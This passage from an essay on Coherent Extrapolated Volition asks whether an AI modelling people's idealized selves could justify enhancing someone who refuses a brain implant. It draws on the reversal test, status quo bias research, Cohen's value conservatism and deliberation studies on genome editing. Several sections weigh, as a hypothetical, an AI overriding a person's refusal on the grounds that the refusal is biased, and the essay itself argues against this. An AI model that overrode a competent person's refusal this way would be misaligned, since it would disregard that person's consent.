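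Better thinking might also be neutral because it helps people get whatever they want. Kazeev and Phan argue that accuracy and competence are preconditions for almost any set of goals, and that CEV's conditions of knowing more and thinking faster take them for granted. They call this an objectivity of means, not of ends. This argument applies to Ana's mistake about dementia, but Ben values the slow thinking itself, and he would lose it by reaching his conclusions faster.

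Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, offer a stronger defence, though they are not discussing CEV. They argue that rival theories of autonomy all require the ability to reason, which includes drawing valid conclusions, understanding the facts and examining one's own values critically. For example, on Frankfurt's kind of theory, an addict has to notice the conflict between craving the drug and wanting to be rid of the craving before she can do anything about it. Brainwashing, manipulation and deception, which are standard examples of violated autonomy, all interfere with reasoning. If this is right, anyone who wants Ben's refusal to count because it is autonomous already cares about how well he reasons. An AI that checked his reasoning would be applying a standard that he shares.

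This justifies looking for gaps in Ben's reasoning, but it less clearly justifies giving his model more reasoning power than any human has. Schaefer and colleagues say that autonomy requires more than reasoning ability. They also consider the view that a person needs only enough reasoning ability to pass a threshold, which Ben presumably does, since he understood the offer. Their argument isn't neutral about the implant, because they conclude that the value of autonomy gives us an extra reason to pursue cognitive enhancement. An AI that accepted this conclusion could override Ben's autonomous refusal on the grounds that the implant would make him more autonomous.

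*Enhancement, Autonomy, and the Limits of Beneficence* is a reply to them about parents who choose their children's genes. It warns that controlling another person's body or mind, even for that person's benefit, "threatens to overstep the moral boundary between persons". The worry is greater for Ben than for a future child, because Ben already exists and can refuse.

### Do growing minds agree?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an assumption they see behind CEV, which they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They choose not to assume convergence,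 pointing to moral disagreements that seem to survive more education and more time to think. In their 2024 paper, they object that CEV treats such disagreements as the result of misunderstanding or too little thought, and assumes that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover.

This reading of the 2004 text is half right. Yudkowsky does predict that knowing more and thinking faster will bring people closer together. But under his formula the AI acts only where people's wishes cohere, and he accepts that it may find nothing that humanity can be said to want. He also thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is one grand theory of morality for everyone to find. Coherence also doesn't require people to want the same things. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) gives the example of two people who each want an apple. If there are two apples,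 they have nothing to disagree about. Similarly, everyone could agree that implants should go only to those who ask for them.

An early post on the forum LessWrong, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, raises a different problem. In its example, a hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief, but with a different education he might have become a vegetarian mathematician who studies cellular automata. The post denies that mathematics is what he "really" wanted all along, because knowledge gives people new goals as well as ways to reach old ones. It also suggests that extrapolated people may agree only because extrapolation has given them the same tools for thinking. One commenter replies that CEV would ask the wiser selves what their earlier selves should want, not what the wiser selves want for themselves. Railton gives the same answer, but it helps only if the mathematician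 can advise the hunter without trying to turn him into a mathematician.

The comments also contain some of the best evidence for the transhumanism charge, though it concerns CEV's early readers more than its text. One commenter compares humanity to children and says that every case he knows of a child not wanting to grow up comes down to fear of death. He then supposes that the post's author has some "unstated objection to super-intelligence" as an ideal for our future selves. He treats becoming superintelligent as part of growing up, and thinks reluctance needs an explanation. Ben would struggle to get an AI built on that assumption to consider his objections. Another commenter imagines a utopia for dogs, made more intelligent and freed from their urge to dominate, and expects that they wouldn't complain afterwards. Someone replies that not complaining afterwards is different from willingly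 choosing the change.

Leibo and colleagues want designers to stop looking for the hidden goal and ask how people who disagree can live together. One answer is a clinic's rule that nobody gets an implant without consent, which lets Chloe and her enhanced neighbours share a town without settling who is right about God. But the 2024 paper acknowledges that communities have regarded terrible things, including slavery, as appropriate. If a future community came to find unenhanced minds offensive, its norms would pressure Chloe even if nobody believed in convergence.

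*Positive Alignment* also doesn't assume a coherent endpoint, but it puts more weight on the individual. It distinguishes guidance that users authorize from goals that others define or enforce for them. Under that rule, an AI could help Dev with his fear if he asked, and would leave Ben alone. Yet the paper draws inspiration from positive psychology, which looks for ways to raise well-being and personal strengths beyond normal levels. It also proposes drawing on theories that equate flourishing with the excellent use of human capacities. Its definition of flourishing could therefore introduce a preference for enhancement, even without a coherent endpoint.

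### Changing one condition

Designers could test whether the conditions themselves lead Ben to favor enhancement by replacing one of them. They would give every model of Ben the same facts and the same 38 years to think, so that none refuses only out of ignorance or haste. One model would also get the larger mind that CEV allows, a second would instead get more years among the people he loves, and a third would get greater humility. The designers would then ask each model whether the actual Ben should have the implant.

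It isn't obvious what the models would say:

| What the designers add | Why Ben might accept | Why he might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A faster, larger mind | Harder problems replace the old struggle | He understands better what slow work gave him |
| A longer life among those he loves | His children have implants and he wants to keep up | Time with them matters more than solving problems |
| More humility | He sees vanity in his love of unaided effort | He doubts that he knows enough to remake his mind |

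Love and humility could each lead Ben to accept enhancement, even though critics of transhumanism may expect them to favour the unenhanced life, so the test isn't rigged to produce refusals. If all three models gave the same answer, the charge of bias would be much weaker in his case. If only the model with the larger mind accepted, the choice of that condition would have decided the result. The condition could still be right, since a larger mind might notice something that the others miss, but the result would show that it involves a value judgment, which the designers have to defend to Ben before they rely on it.

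Yudkowsky would probably worry about cheating, since he calls it gerrymandering to try many starting points to find one that suits you. He would allow the programmers about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6), but he would consider sixteen far too many. The objection is fair if designers use the test to pick their favourite Ben. If they publish the alternatives beforehand and report every answer, the test shows how much their choice of starting point matters, but does not make that choice for them.

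He might also ask where the designers got the idea that humility is an improvement. He says something similar to people who would extrapolate compassion but not hatred. That preference came from a human judgement, which CEV already takes into account through people's wish to be better. But the clause about "the people we wished we were" would also give Ben a faster mind if he wished for one, and he doesn't.

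A remaining defence of the extra neurons, that the first procedure must be able to answer extremely complex questions, is only a reason for the AI to be intelligent. The AI could use all its intelligence to predict what an unenhanced Ben would conclude after 38 years, and its model of him would need no more neurons than he has. To justify adding them, the designers would have to show that an ordinary mind is bound to get this particular question wrong, perhaps because it clings to whatever it already has.

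## Is refusing enhancement a bias that idealization should remove?

Psychologists have good evidence that people tend to prefer what they already have. If that is why Ben refuses the implant, an AI that removes that tendency from its model of him might only be correcting a mistake, as it would be if it corrected Ana's belief about dementia. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord make a similar argument about people who oppose enhancing intelligence, though their argument is not about overriding anyone who turns it down.

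### Mugs and power cuts

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. Random assignment should have given about half the students the gift they liked less, but only about 10% traded. This suggests that about 40% kept a gift they would not have picked if offered both.

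That may not be irrational, since the students could have grown fond of their gifts. Bostrom and Ord think fondness is a less likely explanation in a study of Californian electricity customers, since people are unlikely to become attached to power cuts. The researchers asked two groups, one with much more reliable power than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2% preferred the service they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred theirs, and only 5.8% wanted the reliable service at its higher price.

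### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement has the same cause. They propose asking opponents about a change in the opposite direction, for the following reasons:

1. A trait such as speed of thought can take many values.
2. Few of those values are local optima, meaning points from which a small change either way makes things worse.
3. It would be a surprising coincidence if the present value happened to be one of them.
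4. So anyone who thinks that both an increase and a decrease would be bad should explain why.
5. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

This is only a reason to suspect bias, and a good explanation can remove the suspicion. For example, Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people of current heights.

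They focus mainly on the consequences of enhancement for society, but they say that individuals can use the test on their own decisions. Suppose someone offers Ben a drug that safely slows his thinking, so that a problem he could solve in a month takes him five weeks. He would presumably refuse, and then he has to explain why his present speed is the right one. Saying that he values effort isn't enough, because the drug would give him more of it.

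Ben could answer that he cares about doing the work himself, however long it takes. The test would then be about how much help he gets, and whether he would like less than he has now. If he already wishes he relied less on his calculator, he isn't just defending the present level of help. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test in this way, since he objects to genetic enhancement but also seems to think that parents already influence their children too much. But if Ben would hate to lose his calculator, he has to explain why help stops being acceptable at exactly the point technology had reached when he grew up. One possible explanation is that he can put a calculator down.

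The test is much weaker against Chloe if she wants to leave her mind as God made it. She would refuse the slowing drug for the same reason she refuses the implant, so it is no coincidence that she rejects both. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their method can't fully deal with moral rules of this kind.

They consider four general defences of the status quo, and argue that none of them succeeds against safe, affordable cognitive enhancement:

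- **Evolutionary adaptation.** Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But a taste for sugar that helped our ancestors survive now makes people ill. A larger brain once used more food than it was worth, and useful mutations may never have occurred. Natural selection also favours leaving descendants, which is different from living well.
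- **Transition costs.** The United States might be better off with the metric system, but not by enough to justify switching. Bostrom and Ord reply that people pay such costs once, while the benefits of enhancement last. Dev's fear of surgery is a cost of this kind.
- **Risk.** The results may be worse than anyone expects, but they may also be better. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, could not have foreseen what greater intelligence would bring, including literature and music. Ana's refusal also appeals to risk, but the risk she fears isn't real.
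- **Effects on persons.** Some people think that we should benefit those who exist anyway, and have no duty to turn them into different people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord reply that a moderate enhancement doesn't make someone a different person, and that we don't think it bad for children to grow up.

Bostrom and Ord are more cautious about the last defence when an enhancement is very large. The reversal test is also less decisive for such enhancements, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. It therefore applies more to Ben's implant than to any proposal to make him like galaxy Joe. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord miss one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

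### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to take all four defences into account at once. They imagine a chemical getting into the water supply and causing mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical is about to disappear. With invented numbers, the town's average ability changes like this:

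| Stage | Effect of the chemical | Effect of the therapy | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After the accident | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| After the therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| After the chemical disappears | 0 | +10 | 110 |

Most people would want the therapy at 90. When the chemical disappears, hardly anyone would pour more poison into the water to keep the town at 100. A town that was never poisoned could also reach 110 with the therapy. Bostrom and Ord conclude there is a strong case for using it there too. Anyone who disagrees has to find an important difference between the consequences in the two towns.

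Suppose the chemical has slowed Ben's mind and the clinic offers him the implant to restore it. He would probably accept, since this is treatment. Once the chemical is gone, the implant makes him faster than he has ever been. If he then decides to keep it, he has some reason to reconsider his original refusal. But if he asks the clinic to take it out, status quo bias can't explain his decision, because by then he could keep the faster mind by doing nothing. He has consistently followed the rule of accepting help only when ill.

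This answer is harder to give in the original story, where the therapy is permanent and people could return to 100 only by damaging their brains. Ben could refuse to damage his brain even if he had never wanted a faster mind. He may also have changed in the meantime. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people would have got used to the idea of the therapy, but think this would make too little difference to count against enhancement. The change in Ben could matter more if the implant had altered his values.

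### Keeping what is already there

Ben might instead admit that he prefers his mind partly because it is the one he has, and deny that this is a mistake. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends this kind of attitude in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), where he describes it as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even if something more valuable could replace it.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) explains two of Cohen's reasons for conservatism. First, we can value a particular thing, not only the amount of good in it. On Cohen's view, we should keep Michelangelo's *David* even if its material could have made a slightly more beautiful *Eve*. Second, a thing can matter because of its relation to someone, as a wedding dress matters to the woman who wore it. Cohen applied both ideas to human nature. He would not want genetic engineering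 to remove all our bad features, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish.

Cohen's bias has limits, and he accepts that a large enough gain can justify a replacement. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that includes Cohen's essay, expresses this as a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra value that x has because it exists, we should replace it only if

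y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose Ben's present mind is worth 50 and a faster one would be worth 55, with 8 points added to whichever mind he has. The gain of 5 is less than 8, so he should refuse. Once he has the implant, the faster mind gets the 8 points. Looking back, he has given up 58 and gained 63, so he should be glad he changed. Bader objects that people who follow Cohen may have to regret the prospect of a replacement and then welcome it. If the extra value works like this, Ben's later approval would not show that he was wrong to refuse. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status we should respect than to give them extra points.

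Cohen's view can also favour enhancement. He wanted All Souls, an Oxford college, to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that installing electricity didn't threaten that identity, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would. They think some enhancements, such as a treatment that prevents the normal decline of memory in old age, conserve what people value. Ben could consistently refuse the implant at thirty and accept it at seventy-five to keep the mind he had. At thirty, he has to decide whether the implant would threaten his identity as the tower would threaten the college's.

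### Can idealization remove the bias?

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, asks whether status quo bias would disappear if people were better informed. Sometimes it might, as when someone stays in a bad job because they know little about the alternatives. But experiments also find the bias in cases where a lack of information doesn't seem to explain it. So we can't assume that Ben would lose the bias if he "knew more".

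An AI's designers could remove the bias by hiding from the model which option is the status quo. But Nebel argues that this assumes the status quo is irrelevant, which is what the designers need to show. He compares the approach to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents. Rawls recognized that hiding people's talents from them depends on a moral claim that those talents are irrelevant.

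Suppose an AI models a version of Ben who has forgotten whether he has an implant, and asks which he would prefer. If this version prefers not to have one, the real Ben's refusal doesn't depend on the fact that he currently has no implant. If this version prefers to have one, the refusal probably does depend on that, and the AI would still have to decide whether Ben is making an error or is attached to something worth keeping.

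Nebel thinks a preference for the status quo can be either a bias or reasonable. He imagines a genie offering to switch British traffic to the right-hand side, with no cost or confusion. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to keep left just because that is the present rule. But the biblical Job, who loses his children and later has ten more, has good reason to prefer that the first ones had lived, even if the new ones are just as good. If other valuable things are like Job's children, someone who refuses enhancement can answer the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would destroy something valuable. Nebel calls this a "partial rescue", because the gain may still be worth more than the loss. He also warns that people may give too much weight to preserving what exists, or use it as a rationalization.

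Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should correct for loss aversion by putting gains and losses on one consistent scale. This correction is therefore less neutral than it seemed. If losing an existing good is worse than missing out on an equal one, it would remove one of Ben's reasons along with any bias.

Philosophers still disagree about whether there is such a reason. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* also denies that Cohen's cases support his view, but argues that a different case does, for anyone who shares his attitude. *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle is itself status quo bias turned into a theory. That is a reason to be wary of intuitions that favour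 the principle, but it could still be true even if people believe it because of bias.

*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests that innate inclinations such as status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. But a tendency that helped our ancestors may not help Ben, as Bostrom and Ord's example of sugar shows. *Biases in bioethics* describes a bias in the other direction, "extension bias", which is the tendency to think more is better, and gives arguments for more intelligence as an example. An AI that corrects Ben's attachment to his present mind should also check that its models of him don't favour the implant merely because it offers more.

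### Sour grapes

People may also refuse something because they learned to do without it. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the story. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get, and distinguished these from wants that people deliberately reshape.

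Ben grew up when nobody could buy a faster mind, so perhaps he learned to love slow work because there was no alternative. In the simplest version of this charge, his refusal is sour grapes, and he is consoling himself for not being able to have enhancement. That doesn't fit Ben now, because the clinic has offered it to him and he still doesn't want it. But his refusal might still be a habit from the time when he had no choice.

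Adaptation doesn't always discredit a preference. Nebel discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed repeatedly, and taught herself to prefer painting. Dorsey denies that her new preference makes painting the better life for her, since what is better for someone shouldn't depend on which option is more likely. Nebel thinks this principle is too strong, because it would also rule out good reasons such as transition costs. He adds that we shouldn't have to ignore everything Erin now cares about when we evaluate her life.

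The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of a short child who wants to be the world's best basketball player. She thinks we should often discourage such hopes to prevent disappointment. Nebel replies that the example shows why it would be useful for the child to want something else, but doesn't show that the other thing is better. Nussbaum is much more suspicious when people learn to accept lacking central human capabilities, such as being healthy, educated or able to take part in politics.

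In her 2011 book on women's empowerment, Serene Khader also uses basic flourishing as a standard. She considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose under bad conditions and would probably change under better ones. She still wants aid workers to deliberate with people who have such preferences rather than assume that they can't choose for themselves. Ben's refusal doesn't meet the first condition, because he is healthy and his mind works well. That could change if people without implants could no longer find work or follow public debates, though the unfairness of that society would then be part of the problem.

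Elizabeth Barnes has defended disabled people against the charge that they are content only because they have adapted. A critic who dismisses their testimony as adaptation may already be assuming that disability makes a life worse, which the testimony gives us reason to doubt. Nebel notes that a disability may lead someone to valuable projects and relationships, which can reasonably affect how that person judges the disability. To people with implants, Ben's memory might look like a disability. To dismiss his contentment as adaptation, they would need evidence that something is wrong with his life besides its being unlike theirs.

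### Wanting enhancement because others have it

People can adapt to pressure by wanting more as well as by wanting less. Suppose a programmer at a firm where everyone competes for promotion loses 5 points of satisfaction by getting the implant and gains 2 from thinking faster. Being the only one with an implant adds 10 points, and being the only one without subtracts 10. If nobody has an implant, everyone scores 0, and anyone who then gets one alone scores 7. If everybody else has one, the programmer scores −3 with it and −10 without. Each person therefore does better by getting the implant whatever the others do, but when everyone gets it, they all end up at −3 instead of 0.

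After a few years the programmers might say that slow work never mattered to them. They could have learned this from experience, or they could be reconciling themselves to an implant they had little freedom to refuse. An AI could ask whether they would still want the implant if none of their rivals had one. It should ask the same about an idealized self who accepts the implant, especially if that self's simulated friends and colleagues were all enhanced.

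Competition can also make refusal look foolish when only one person resists a bad trend. If Ben were one of these programmers, he would lose 10 points by refusing, and an AI concerned only with his score would recommend the implant. But an AI that could help everyone might do better to change how the firm awards promotions.

### From a biased refusal to an override

Suppose, though, that status quo bias does affect Ben's refusal. An argument for giving him the implant would still need several more steps:

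1. The bias affects Ben's decision.
2. Without it, he would accept the implant.
3. Accepting would be better for him.
4. Someone may therefore give him the implant without his consent.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because Ben may have other sufficient reasons to refuse. The third doesn't follow from the second, because even an unbiased person can choose badly. The fourth needs a premise about who may decide what happens to Ben's brain, which experiments on bias can't establish.

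The mug experiment shows both kinds of gap. About nine students in ten kept their gift, and perhaps four of those nine would have preferred the other one if they had been choosing between the two. The experimenters couldn't tell which four. Swapping the gifts of everyone who declined to trade would have left most of them with something they liked less. An AI that could read minds might identify the right four, but if it swapped their gifts, it would still be taking away something they wanted to keep.

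Pugh and colleagues mention another explanation of the wedding dress case, which is that we may have to let the bride keep the dress simply because it is hers, whether or not it has any special value. If so, she doesn't have to pass a test for bias to keep it. Similarly, Cohen's and Nebel's arguments could help Ben show that his refusal is sensible, but his claim to decide about his own brain may not depend on them. Medical law often lets patients who are able to decide refuse treatment, even when the choice is unwise.

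Bostrom and Ord don't supply the missing premise either. They ask only whether the long-term consequences of cognitive enhancement would be good, and leave open whether there are side constraints, which are limits on what we may do, however much good breaking them would do. In a footnote about stopping people from growing taller, they mention "respect for individual autonomy" as an important side constraint.

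The gap is hard to fill by claiming that biased people are unable to decide. Status quo bias seems so common that this claim would disqualify a large part of humanity, probably including many people who accept implants. The argument would need evidence of something much more severe in Ben's case, such as a fear so strong that he couldn't consider the offer at all.

An AI that suspects bias could ask the actual Ben the reversal questions about the slowing drug, the calculator and the poisoned water, and give him time to answer. If he finds that he was only clinging to what he knew, he can go back to the clinic and ask for the implant himself.

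## Do people change their minds about enhancement when they learn more and deliberate?

We don't know whether facts and time to think would change Ben's answer. Researchers can't recreate CEV's "if we knew more", but they have taught people about genome editing, let them discuss it for hours or days, and recorded their votes. In the best before-and-after study, from South Africa, people became more supportive of editing embryos to prevent serious disease, but their views on enhancing talents or looks did not clearly change. Most of this research is about rules for embryos, so it is limited evidence about an adult who refuses an implant.

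### Where opinion stands

Surveys on brain implants are the most relevant to Ben, because they are about enhancing people's own brains. Pew Research Center surveyed more than 4,700 US adults in 2016 (*Americans worried about using gene editing, brain chip implants and synthetic blood*, 2016), and 66% said they would not want a brain enhancement, while 32% said they would (*U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*, 2016). In November 2021, Pew asked about a surgically implanted chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately, which is close to what the clinic offers Ben. At most half of US adults thought they would want one (*What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement*, 2022).

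EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices*, from November 2026, describes a newer survey of 500 US consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In it, 39% were interested in brain sensing without surgery for sleep, focus or mood. Interest in a headband that someone can take off doesn't show that Americans have become more open to implants.

Opinion on gene editing depends heavily on its purpose and on the country. *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a 2020 Pew study of 20 countries. In the median country, 60% thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life, but only 14% said the same of editing to make the baby more intelligent. In India, 64% supported editing for intelligence, while 86% in Japan called it a misuse of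 technology.

Much of the recent research is about choosing embryos, which doesn't alter anybody. In polygenic embryo screening, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and uses many genetic variants to estimate each one's chances of developing a disease or trait. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,435 US adults, and 72% approved of people using the screening. Approval of selecting embryos was 77% for physical health conditions, but 36% for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits. On screening for intelligence, 37% approved and 23% were uncertain.

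Other groups are more hostile. The Federalist's *Poll* (2025), an article in a conservative magazine, reports that most Trump voters want to outlaw embryo screening for looks, personality or projected intelligence. A January 2026 survey of Muslim undergraduates, *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, found about 55% against embryo screening and 20.5% for it. One student thought screening would go against Allah's will, while another wanted to accept it unless it conflicted with religion. Chloe's fellow believers might also disagree about whether their faith forbids the implant.

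### Refusing to look

In August 2026, Edmond Awad and colleagues published *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, which examines separately whether people want genetic information and how they use it. They asked 735 US adults whether they would test embryos for four attributes. They gave another 732 the test results for pairs of embryos and asked them to choose one from each pair. The figures below come from the University of Oxford's press release, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*. The last column shows how much less often people chose an embryo with a raised chance of the attribute than one with an average chance.

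| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

On average, people were more willing to test for heart disease and vision impairment than for low IQ and antisocial behaviour. But those who had the results avoided the last two nearly as much as heart disease, and more than vision impairment. A study of 623 adults in China produced a similar pattern. Awad describes declining to test as deliberate ignorance, and points out that people who do so may still care.

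The experiment doesn't establish that people who refuse such information secretly want what it would lead them to choose. Different people answered the two questions, and those in the second group had to pick an embryo, so anyone in that group who would have refused testing had no way to say so. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledge that current tests predict traits such as cognitive ability much less well than their scenarios implied.

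Awad and colleagues found that 61% of respondents were open to testing for non-medical traits, more than in earlier work. They think much of the difference may come from wording, because they asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier researchers had asked about selecting for high IQ. Avoiding a low IQ is closer to preventing a disability than to enhancement, so these results may not apply to a healthy adult who wants to think faster.

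Deliberate ignorance is a problem for any AI that predicts what people would want if they knew more facts. Suppose Ben declines to find out how many points the implant would add to his test scores, because he expects that knowing would keep bothering him. An AI that adds the number to its model of him might conclude that he would accept the implant. The information would really have changed the answer, but the AI would have reached that answer by ignoring Ben's reason for not wanting to know.

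### A deliberation in South Africa

Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues recruited people on Facebook and gave them reading material on heritable genome editing, meaning changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants would inherit. Candidates had to answer every question correctly in an exam on the material. Some took it more than 100 times, so the researchers kept only the 70 who passed within ten attempts. They chose 30 with varied backgrounds, and 29 took part.

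The participants met on Zoom on three consecutive evenings, for about eight hours in total, and discussed 13 proposals in small groups and then together. Each proposal would let parents edit an embryo for a particular purpose, assuming editing was safe and effective. Participants could answer "always", "subject to conditions" or "never". The table shows how many answered "always" a week before and a week after the meetings, for the eight proposals on which Thaldar and colleagues give both figures. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if only chance were at work.

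| Purpose of the edit | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a serious heritable disease | 65% | 93% | .033 |
| Prevent Down's syndrome | 45% | 79% | .018 |
| Prevent deafness or blindness | 66% | 79% | .405 |
| Prevent asthma or eczema | 24% | 38% | .18 |
| Prevent albinism | 21% | 28% | .405 |
| Immunity to tuberculosis (TB) | 38% | 59% | .019 |
| Immunity to HIV | 41% | 59% | .127 |
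| Immunity to flu or colds | 14% | 24% | .782 |

Deliberation didn't increase support for every proposal. Opposition to editing for immunity to Covid-19 rose from 24% to 41%, although this change could also be due to chance. At the end, significant majorities opposed four other proposals, which would have let parents influence a child's talents, personality, sexual orientation or looks. Opinion on these had not changed significantly.

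With so few people, though, the researchers could detect only large shifts. Opposition to Covid-19 immunity rose from 7 people to 12, and even that wasn't statistically significant. So views on enhancement may have moved somewhat without the study detecting it. The positive results are also less reliable than they look. The researchers tested 13 proposals, and a strict threshold that allows for this would be about .004 (.05/13), which none of the changes reaches.

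The participants had also learned the facts before they first voted, because they had already passed the exam. The study therefore mainly tests how discussion affects informed people. It provides little evidence about what would happen to someone like Ana, who starts out with a false belief.

On the usual definition, immunity to TB is an enhancement, because a healthy body doesn't ordinarily have it. The participants cared more about whether an edit served health, and how serious the disease was, than about whether it counted as an enhancement. This suggests that learning and discussion might make people more favourable to some enhancements but not others. Ben's implant would improve memory and reasoning, which are more like the talents that most participants didn't want parents to edit.

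Some participants argued that parents would follow fashion and reduce human diversity, and others that a child's traits should be the child's own choice. Higher intelligence was a harder case because it might benefit all of society, but participants also worried about creating people who could not identify with those who hadn't been edited. The argument about the child's own choice counts against anybody else choosing an implant for Ben, but not against him having one if he wants it.

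### Citizens' juries in Britain and Australia

A citizens' jury is a small group of people who hear from experts, deliberate, and make recommendations. In September 2022, 21 people met near Cambridge for four days to discuss whether there were "any circumstances" in which the UK government should consider changing the law to allow human embryos to be edited for serious genetic conditions. All of them had a genetic condition or a close relative with one. *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023) reports that the project's leader, Anna Middleton, told them that they were not talking about enhancements.

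Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) records that, after two days of expert evidence, 16 jurors voted yes, 2 voted no and 3 didn't know. Some then complained that the word "any" in the question made it difficult to say no. The campaign group GMWatch gives the final vote as 17 to 4. Curato and colleagues write instead that all the jurors wanted the government to consider debating a change, but that a minority thought the debate should not happen now.

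In Wellcome Connecting Science's *Citizens' jury votes for government to begin serious discussion*, Middleton recalls seeing people's views shift over the four days. We can't tell from the votes how much the expert evidence caused this, because the first vote came after the experts had finished. The change from 16 to 17 was small, but several people could have changed their minds in opposite directions.

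One juror's account of their own life is more revealing than the votes. At 16, just after being diagnosed with a genetic condition, they would have wanted it removed. Now nearly 50 and happy, they would keep it, because they think it is a large part of why their life is good. But they added that they might answer differently a week before their next operation. This juror has far more relevant experience than any lecture could give them, and still expects their answer to depend on when they are asked. An AI that modelled them at a single moment could easily mistake a temporary view for a settled one.

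Curato and colleagues also noticed that jurors from ethnic minorities repeatedly tried to raise unequal access to healthcare, but the subject got little discussion at the tables. This bears on CEV's clause about people who "had grown up farther together". If Chloe were one of a few believers in a large simulated conversation, she might change her mind because she heard a good argument or because nobody responded to hers.

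The 23 members of the Australian Citizens' Jury on Human Genome Editing, which met in Canberra in June 2021, considered the broader question of the conditions under which any human genome editing might be acceptable. According to Nicol and colleagues in *Genome editing: formulating an Australian community response*, the organisers chose jurors with different backgrounds and different positions on editing. They surveyed the jurors before, during and after the event, recruited 21 other people as a control group, and later surveyed 1,008 members of the public.

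This is a much better design for testing whether deliberation changes minds, because a control group can show how much opinion would have shifted anyway. However, the executive summary gives the jury's recommendations but not how many members changed their positions. Most wanted editing restricted to relieving suffering, improving quality of life and reducing childhood deaths, with a ban on heritable editing for enhancement. They were cautiously optimistic about medical uses, but the jury's views still varied widely afterwards, as did those of the control group, the public and the experts.

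Learning about gene editing can evidently surprise people without settling their worries. In the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*, juror Stephen Merrett recalls being "gobsmacked" by how far the technology had come. Another juror, Ena Galuega, was concerned about enhanced soldiers and "designer babies". Learning what editing can do might make such fears seem more realistic.

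### A decision about one's own body

*Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* describes a more dramatic change of mind outside the debate on enhancement, in a jury on the PSA test (a blood test for prostate cancer). Before the meeting, all 10 men on the jury were willing to take the test. Afterwards, only one was (12% of the men who answered). The share of all jurors who thought the test useful fell from 71% to 31%.

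These men changed their minds from yes to no about a test on their own bodies. Presumably they wanted to stay healthy both before and after the meeting, but learned that the test was a less reliable way to do so than they had thought. Ana could similarly go from refusing the implant to accepting it if she learned that it was a better way to get what she already wants. The men's change of mind is also a reason not to give information only to people who refuse, since some people who now accept the implant might change their minds if clinics explained it better.

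### When information divides people

More information doesn't always lead people to agree. In *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying*, Walker, Egan and colleagues (2019) asked 15 New Zealanders to deliberate for two and a half days on whether the law should allow assisted dying. They didn't reach a consensus. Several changed their positions, some ending up strongly in favour and others strongly opposed.

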